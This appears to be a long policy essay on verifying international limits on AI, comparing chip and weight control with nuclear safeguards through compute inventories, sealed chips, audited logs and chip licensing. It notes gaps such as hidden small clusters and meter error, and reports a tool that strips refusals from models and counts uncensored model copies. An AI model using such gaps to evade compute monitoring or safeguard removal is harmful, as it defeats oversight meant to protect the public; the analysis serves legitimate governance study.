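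Chips also age faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so plutonium hidden in the 1970s could still be used in a bomb. AI chips lose much of their commercial value within a few years as faster ones arrive, so a country that can't buy new chips gradually falls behind.

### Eight chips or a hundred thousand

A 1 TB model nearly fills the 1,128 GB of memory in a server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. The remaining 128 GB hold the text the model is working on. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

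Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in having more memory, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The table compares the number of chips needed with the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, assuming the world has about 560 tonnes of plutonium already separated from spent fuel.

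| Purpose | Amount | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 1 TB model | 8 chips | 0.00004% |
| Making a plutonium bomb | 8 kg | 0.0014% |
| Training a leading model, low estimate | 10,000 chips | 0.05% |
| Training a leading model, high estimate | 100,000 chips | 0.5% |

The smaller training cluster's share of the chip stock is about 35 times as large as the share of the plutonium stock needed for one bomb. The eight-chip server's share is about one thirty-fifth of the bomb's. On this measure, looking for secret training is easier than the IAEA's task with plutonium, but looking for secret use of a finished model is harder.

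A violator would need only a small share of the 20 million chips, so inspectors would have to account for almost all of them. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips by counting alone, they would have to account for all but 9,999, or 99.95%. For a cluster of 100,000, they would need to account for 99.5%. To rule out a single eight-chip server, they could miss only seven chips, so they would have to account for more than 99.9999%.

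Concentrated ownership of chips makes training easier to control. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the computing power shipped in that period.

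If inspectors watched only the five companies, they would miss 29% of the stock, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for 58 clusters of 100,000 chips. Clusters that size need large buildings and power supplies, which inspectors can look for instead of tracing every chip. But the same stock could also supply 725,000 eight-chip servers, each small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

Running models also takes less raw computing power than it used to. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press article on the same research, gives one reason: Epoch AI used a model to estimate that NVIDIA's GB300 has eight times the H200's capacity to run agents. In a test with Kimi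 K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed. A limit based on raw computing power would still allow the use of trained models to grow each year.

Chip controls can limit the scale at which a stolen model is used. A small group might be able to get advice on building a weapon from a model running on eight chips, but they couldn't run thousands of agents at once on so few. Monitoring large data centres would therefore make mass cyberattacks harder, but it wouldn't stop a few people from consulting a stolen model.

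*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments must act before a dangerous model exists. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside monitored sites.

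The limit would seriously hinder training. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But a server with eight H200s, which has half the permitted computing power, can run a 1 TB model. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

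### Sealed and switched-off chips

The simplest way to enforce such limits is to switch the chips off. Inspectors would check serial numbers against an inventory, seal the racks, install cameras and read the electricity meter. A hall with 10,000 chips should draw about 11 megawatts when all are working, so a reading near zero would be good evidence that they are idle. Inspectors would see the building and its equipment but learn nothing about models, code or customers' data.

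Controlling the chips needs little new technology. Barnett and colleagues give data centre inspections and continuous monitoring their highest rating for technical readiness, which means they face no technological hurdles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's 2024 study also says inspections would be possible almost immediately if governments granted access.

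Shutting down the chips also stops harmless work. A government that left the agreement could restart its chips quickly, much as North Korea restarted its reactor, though broken seals and rising power use would warn other states. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI models.

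### A list of approved models

A less drastic rule would let data centres run only models on an agreed list. The owner of each approved model would register a cryptographic commitment to it, such as the file's hash. When a machine loaded a model, the chip or a device on the network cable would produce a commitment for that file, and inspectors would check whether it matched a registered one.

A list of banned files would not block a converted copy of a model, such as NVIDIA's version of Kimi K3, even if the original were on the list. If a data centre could run only approved files, it could not run the copy until someone approved it.

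To decide what belongs on the list, inspectors must know what a model can do. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the treaty's parties would build and guard together. A model's owner would send in the weights, and the centre would confirm that they matched the commitment and run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the building. Inspectors would see the commitments and test results, while the weights, code and users' requests would stay secret.

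Some leading chips already have the confidential computing features that one version of this scheme needs, but adding new ones would take several years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think separate devices on the network are more promising, because rival states could make them together in older factories. They believe engineers might design and deploy such devices in as little as several months of concentrated work, but they leave open how hard and expensive the full scheme would be.

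They judge that rules on data centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. That seems optimistic, since they also say researchers still have to produce a realistic plan for the neutral data centre.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors could instead let a data centre work normally and check its records afterwards. The operator would log each job, including the model, the input and the output. Inspectors would choose some jobs at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trust. A small sample is enough, as with the random blocks that test whether a developer still has its file. If 1% of the log entries are false, repeating 300 jobs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, however many jobs the data centre has run.

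Rerunning a computation doesn't always reproduce the result exactly, even when nobody has cheated. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually a word in the model's answer. Many models also choose words partly at random, so the log has to include the random numbers they used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), examines ways to control these differences.

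A sample can show that the logged work is genuine, but inspectors also need to know whether the log is complete. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips could have done, then comparing that estimate with the log.

Running 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If the estimate is accurate to 5%, up to 360,000 chip-hours could be missing from the log, equal to 500 chips working all month. Those chips would be far too few to train a leading model in the usual way, but enough to keep a 1 TB model running on 62 servers. As with plutonium in a reprocessing plant, a small percentage error on a large total can hide a dangerous amount, although the missing chip-hours are dangerous only if the model already exists.

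The inspectors would learn whether the repeated jobs matched and how much work remained unexplained. If the trusted cluster is secure, the weights and the users' requests never leave it. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested, and they expect that people could get round the technical checks until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though Baker and colleagues are less sure than Scher and Thiergart how well these would work.

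### Chips that need a licence

Under a licensing scheme, each chip would work only for a fixed period or number of operations, after which its owner would need a new signed code. The issuer would see which chips the renewal requests covered and could refuse requests from owners who had broken the rules. The issuer would not learn what the chips were computing unless the licence named a particular model.

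The same system might show roughly where a chip is. MIRI describes a method in which servers exchange signals with the chip and measure the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds must be less than 500 km away. Like confidential computing, this method is only as reliable as the chip's protection against a well-resourced attacker, and MIRI considers that protection too weak at present.

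Licensing is the least mature scheme. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls on chip use their lowest rating, which is for technologies that have no working prototype or whose main features are still undefined. These controls include the flexHEG enclosures, which could also encrypt a model's weights.

Licences built into new chips would spread quickly because the stock of chips is growing fast. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, licensed chips would make up 62% of computing power after one year and 85% after two. Scher and colleagues warn against taking comfort from such percentages, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could fill 200 clusters of 100,000 chips each.

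Governments would also have to agree on who issues the licences, since the issuer could switch off another country's chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would guard against abuse, but a country with an ally among those parties could probably count on keeping its chips running.

### Small sites, smuggling, armies and better methods

These proposals work best for a small number of very large data centres. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a single server running a stolen model is outside their scope. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres too.

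Chips already in circulation are also hard to control. If the estimate for 2024 is right, more chips were smuggled to China in one year than a large training cluster needs, though they probably went to many buyers. Scher and colleagues propose searching for unregistered chips with sales records, reports from owners, data on power use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

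Hidden chips get harder to find as the total stock grows. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that the world is on course for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips by counting, inspectors would then have to account for 99.995% of the total.

Armies are unlikely to welcome inspectors. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of work. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. They also want researchers to study portable data centres that inspectors could check before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. The IAEA has never solved this problem for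 the five recognised nuclear powers, whose weapons programmes it does not inspect.

The most serious doubt may be that AI needs less compute over time. The lowest estimate Barnett cites, which Scher and colleagues also use, is that compute needs fall threefold a year. Even at that rate, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as perhaps impossible and certainly wrong.

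They would therefore restrict research into better training methods. They argue this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A single discovery can also bring more than an average year's progress. By the estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Even a well-run system of chip inspections might therefore protect against secret training for only a few years.

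### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Dodge studies national security at a US think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control was designed for weapons that inspectors can count, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector's inventory would be identical in both cases.

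They also expect China to sign an agreement and break it, as Germany did with the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did with arms control treaties. American courts would hold American companies to the rules, they argue, while the Chinese government would protect its own. Since China is behind in both models and chips, an agreement that in practice slowed only American companies would help it catch up. They want the United States to advance as fast as possible and, with its allies, deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and access to cloud computing.

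Their point about the legal brief is a good objection to any treaty that tries to regulate what people do with AI. It is weaker against a limit on training, because an inspector can check how many operations a run used without knowing what the model is for. Their own policy also depends on tracking chips. They cite smuggling through Singapore as evidence that nobody could enforce an agreement, but the same smuggling weakens the export controls they favour. They could fairly answer that an export ban still slows an opponent even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty that one side violates may restrain only the side that obeys it.

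Earlier proposals had addressed the fear of cheating. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China don't trust each other, and their proposal would let each check compliance independently. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to verify it and led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019. The example therefore supports both sides of the argument. Russia's record was as bad as Dodge and Hochberg would expect, but the United States detected the violation and could respond.

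Dodge and Hochberg's argument about relative advantage is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's lead. They think this is worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and a race would leave little time to reduce it. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could reasonably prefer to keep the lead. Baker and colleagues propose a more modest deal, in which China could buy more American chips if inspectors could verify how it used them.

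Both strategies depend on chip production staying concentrated. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of the main bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect the longer figure only under strict controls. Harack and colleagues want up to five years to build their verification system. If a government waits for a dangerous model to appear before starting that work, chips may by then be as hard to control as Dodge and Hochberg say they already are.

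## Does copying defeat the comparison with fissile material?

If chips become hard to control within ten years, governments will have to rely more on controlling the weights themselves. Sceptics think this is impossible because weights are so easy to copy. They are right about published models, but their argument is weaker for a model with only one or a few holders, and it leaves out much of how nuclear control has worked.

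### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear controls work because fissile material is scarce, conserved (whatever a thief takes is missing from the store) and detectable.
2. Weights are none of these things.
3. Nothing else about weights does the same job.
4. So governments can't control weights in a comparable way.

Two American policy researchers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, come closest to holding this view in full, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input. Chips are the nearest candidate, but smugglers already move them, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need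 for them.

Klyman and Piliero accept the first two premises but only part of the third. They think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, because few countries make the chips, but that it is "next to impossible" to stop a model from spreading once it exists. They also think nuclear control has an advantage unrelated to scarcity. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know which activities to worry about. But the same abilities that let a model help chemists find new drugs could also help someone design nerve agents.

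In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett responds to RAND's study of how developers should protect their weights. He considers its advice sound for something like a company's staff database but useless for leading AI models, because the history of software leads him to expect that companies that give their technology away will beat those that guard it.

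### How far nuclear secrecy held

Governments have guarded nuclear information as well as nuclear material, and information can be copied. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone worked it out. It also ended Britain's access to this information, even though Britain had helped build the first bombs.

By then the Soviet Union already had the design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium.

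Secrecy also failed to stop people from working out bomb designs for themselves. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without access to secrets, and within about three years they had a credible plan. In 1979, the US government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, when a newspaper published similar material.

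The closest nuclear parallel to stolen weights is Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs. In the early 1970s, Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco, the European enrichment company. He copied plans and supplier lists, then returned to Pakistan in December 1975. Urenco still had its plans, so no inventory would have shown a loss. Pakistan produced weapons-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s.

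Khan's network then sold the designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran bought its first set in 1987 and announced 19 years later, in April 2006, that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade. Libya paid for thousands of centrifuges and received plans for a bomb. In October 2003, American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later the Libyan government gave up its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no evidence that it had enriched any uranium.

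Swiss investigators seized electronic bomb designs from members of the Tinner family, engineers who had worked with Khan. In 2008 the government announced that it had shredded the files to keep them from terrorists. The following year, officials found more copies in the federal prosecutor's archive. Nobody knows how many other copies the customers and middlemen of Khan's network made.

Centrifuge plans, the part of the nuclear system that anyone could copy, leaked to at least four countries, but the leak alone gave none of them a bomb. They also needed special steel, precisely made parts, uranium and years of practice. This supports the first premise, since the material was the main obstacle. It also shows that a system of control can survive a leak if the thief still lacks something scarce. A thief who steals weights lacks much less than Libya did, because a weights file is a finished product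 that needs only a suitable server, whereas centrifuge plans are instructions for building a factory.

The first premise is also incomplete, because scarcity doesn't explain why so many capable countries have no bomb. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,000 times the IAEA's significant quantity, and has never built a weapon. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of the countries on his list (Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden) never built any, although all were rich and technically advanced. They held back because of alliances, treaties and domestic politics. Similar pressures could work on governments that hold a dangerous model, but they would have little effect on a criminal group.

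Raw uranium is not especially scarce either. Baker points out that uranium sources and nuclear plants are fairly spread out. States have kept enriched or separated material scarce by monitoring the plants that make it.

### Uranium that copies, and weights that run on one machine

The second premise combines three properties, and changing one at a time helps. Suppose a thief could make a perfect copy of 25 kg of highly enriched uranium and leave the original in its store. The uranium would still be hard to make in the first place and would still give off radiation. But material accountancy would show nothing missing after a theft, and the thief could copy the copy. America's purchase of 500 tonnes of Russian bomb uranium would have achieved little if someone had copied one bomb's worth beforehand.

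Governments would probably treat the uranium as they treat weapon designs. They would keep it at fewer sites, let fewer people near it and stop selling it abroad.

Guards who prevent nine out of ten thefts of ordinary uranium prevent about nine tenths of the bombs those thefts would have produced. If uranium could be copied, the one remaining theft could supply everyone, so the guards would achieve something only by delaying the first theft or catching the thief before the copies spread.

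This makes the number of copies very important. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of leaking in a year, the earlier formula for the risk of theft over t years becomes

1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If p = 0.1%, the chance of a leak from the 150 files in the earlier Mistral example is about 14% in one year and 53% in five. With three locked copies, it is 0.3% in one year and 1.5% in five. Real leaks are not independent, since one dishonest administrator might have access to all 150 files, but a developer can still cut the risk greatly by keeping fewer copies.

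Suppose a model's weights worked on only one machine. People could still copy the file, but the copies would be useless without that machine. Inspectors could seal the machine, monitor its power supply and notice if anyone took it away. For practical purposes, the model would be as scarce and as hard to duplicate as a bar of plutonium, although its owner could still misuse it.

A lock that releases its key only to a protected chip is already an imperfect version of this. The second premise therefore applies to unencrypted weights, and whether it is true of a particular model depends partly on how the developer protected the weights before the first copy left its control.

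### One holder, a few holders and everyone

If only the developer has the weights, it can reduce the risk that they are copied. Sceptics have a better objection, which is that other models may serve as substitutes. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a defence of open models by a free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one company's model controls the capability or only who can use it easily. The same question would apply to one country's controls on uranium if a neighbouring country were giving it away.

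When only a few organizations hold a model's weights, security depends on the weakest of them. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for its customers. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that Fireworks later admitted the break-in had gone further than it first said, and that the intruders had looked at some customers' data and the weights of unfinished models. The security firm Wiz counted at least nine AI development platforms that reported intrusions that month. Fireworks can change its passwords, but if the intruders copied any of the weights, it can't get those copies back.

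After publication, the second premise is true. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have been downloaded more than a billion times. Even a release withdrawn within hours can be permanent. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it the same day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic answers. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online.

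### Earlier attempts to control things that copy

The third premise concerns what can replace scarcity. Some evidence on this comes from four earlier cases in which a government or a company tried to restrict something that anyone could copy.

Until the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people abroad were soon using it. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a later version back into computers.

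The controls barely delayed determined users. Companies complied, because they had products to sell and courts could fine them. American firms shipped foreign customers browsers with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in eight days with the computers at his institute. Ordinary users outside the United States mostly had only this weak protection until the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, so for them the controls worked for most of a decade. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could exploit this.

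AT&T had a commercial reason for restricting the source code of Unix, its operating system. From the 1970s it let universities use the code for research under strict legal conditions. Muffett, who began working with large computers in 1985, recalls that people largely ignored the conditions and secretly passed copies around. Photocopies of a line-by-line commentary on the code by the Australian lecturer John Lions circulated for nearly twenty years.

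Students and researchers hardly had to wait, but businesses did because they needed licences. Despite the leaked copies, AT&T kept its control over businesses until about 1995, when Linux, which volunteers had written from scratch, became a credible replacement. Muffett concludes that openness wins, which may be right as a prediction about business. But that conclusion is of little use for judging dangerous models, because AT&T wanted licence fees and nobody came to harm when a student read its code. A government that wanted to keep a weapon-making tool out of use for twenty years would be pleased to restrict businesses as well as AT&T did, but alarmed if students got access as easily.

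The film industry encrypted its DVDs and gave the keys only to licensed makers of players. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. The protection lasted about three years, until October 1999, when a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two others released DeCSS, a program that removed it. The encryption failed because a single licensed company had hidden its key badly.

American courts ordered websites to remove DeCSS, but people printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. The courts had more success with companies. In 2009 a judge stopped the software firm RealNetworks from selling a program for copying DVDs, although free ones had been available online for nearly ten years.

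The most serious case involved hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers, and the NSA reportedly kept it secret for more than five years. On 14 April 2017, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it with other NSA tools. The security firm Symantec later found that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some of the tools since at least March 2016, more than a year before the leak.

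Once EternalBlue had been published, controlling access to it no longer worked. Within 28 days, the WannaCry attack had used it to reach more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupt British hospitals. The NotPetya attack used it in June, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. But Microsoft had released a Windows patch on 14 March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. That gave computer owners a month to install it before the leak, and 59 days before WannaCry. Those who had installed it were protected against EternalBlue, though many had not.

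The record supports the third premise for published files, since no authority recalled any of them. A secret could last for years while it had only one holder. After a leak, the law still restrained companies but did very little about individuals. Legal restraints on companies are a poor substitute for scarcity if the fear is that one small group will use a model to make a weapon, but they work better if the fear is that a harmful product will reach millions of people through ordinary shops and apps.

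Large models are also easier to control than the earlier cases in some ways. DeCSS, a program to unlock DVDs, fits on a T-shirt and ran on any home computer. Kimi K3 would fill about a billion printed pages, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and retrain. These obstacles shrink as models of the same ability get smaller. Muffett points out that less than two years after the first leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers.

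### What is still tried after publication

Websites that host models can take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the release of weights irreversible but considers removal a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Such a user may give up if a search on the main sites finds nothing.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research firm 10a Labs counted models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately modified to remove refusals. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 for each original. Deleting an original does not remove its compressed versions, because other people publish them from their own accounts, and some are on a separate site, Ollama.

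However, three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions. One of them, which had published 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. If the other two disappeared too, 3,959 versions would remain, still more than one per original on average. Others could also make replacements, since a free tool released in late 2025 removes a model's refusals with one command. After it appeared, the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. A host that wanted to keep uncensored models off its site would therefore also have to remove the ordinary models they are made from.

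The figures on use are more encouraging for efforts to limit access. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Growth in new applications picked up in mid-2025, months before the new tool, when Ollama was making such models easier to install. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face. Convenience seems to affect use more than the number of available models does. If so, removing a dangerous model from the easiest source would reduce its use even if copies remained elsewhere.

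Copies of some image models have stayed public after platforms removed the originals. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models built for harmful services, found that 12% of those on one archive site had been banned by their original platforms but were still public there. After earlier removals, people who make sexual deepfakes archived more than 5,000 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Image models are mostly small, so volunteers can store thousands of them. Fewer people would keep a copy of a 1.56 TB file, but one copy on a file-sharing network would be enough for others to download it.

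Export controls are the other remaining tool. In January 2025, the US government adopted a rule to control the weights of the most advanced models but exempted any that a developer had published. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, officials justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The government stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. In September 2026, Khawam argued that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The open question is who still depends on something a government can withhold once a model has been published.

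A developer needs chips for its next model. In July 2026, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which would bar American firms from supplying them without a licence. Listing a developer could slow its next model, but it would not remove copies of a model it had already published from people's computers.

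Cloud companies and other businesses also have something to lose. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling services around them. A government can ban its own companies from buying those services or hosting the model. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Experience with encryption suggests he is largely right, but stopping legitimate companies would still help against harms that depend on mass distribution.

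Action is most effective before publication, in the developer's own country. In the autumn of 2026, China proposed new export controls that could cover its open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, judges that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, but isn't doing so. Chinese developers now publish many of the strongest open models, so their government could do more to keep the next dangerous one private than all the hosting sites together could do after its release.

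An American law against publishing weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In the 1990s, a mathematician named Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption rules and persuaded a federal appeals panel that source code counts as speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again. Weights are further from ordinary language than source code, because nobody can read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

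### What a delay is worth

Defenders of control mostly accept that weights can be copied. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the third premise. In place of scarcity, they propose three partial barriers: keeping track of chips, protecting the weights from theft, and having AI companies screen users' requests, as firms that make DNA to order check for dangerous viruses.

The barriers are also meant to stop only terrorists and small hostile states, while the great powers would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. If so, a major government could steal a model without defeating the policy, as long as it kept the file to itself. Publishing a model would defeat most of the policy, because terrorists could download the model without having to steal it or get past a company's screening.

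Baker's evidence concerns the first premise and the inference from it to the conclusion. The best nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA first checked only research reactors, then every declared plant, and only later looked seriously for secret ones. Baker also thinks the agreements with North Korea and Iran, which later collapsed, probably slowed both countries' nuclear programmes. Nuclear control has often been incomplete and temporary, so another control can be both and still be "comparable" to it. However, Baker's proposals concern the large numbers of chips used for training, so they don't answer the second premise, which is about finished weights.

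Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give a country time before others catch up, but they ask what it would do with that time. They would rather see governments improve existing safety and standards bodies than build an IAEA for AI. They also argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. If that is right, partial control still brings a benefit by limiting an opponent to a weaker model or fewer chips.

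For finished weights, the disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a delay lasts and whether anyone can use it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is a rough upper limit on the delay one developer can gain by locking its model away. Five months is valuable if the danger is that the model finds holes in widely used software. The developer can report the holes, software makers can repair them, and users can install the repairs, provided they act faster than many Windows users did in 2017. The same delay would help much less against a new virus. Even with enormous funding in 2020, the first widely authorised vaccines came about eleven months after the coronavirus genome was published.
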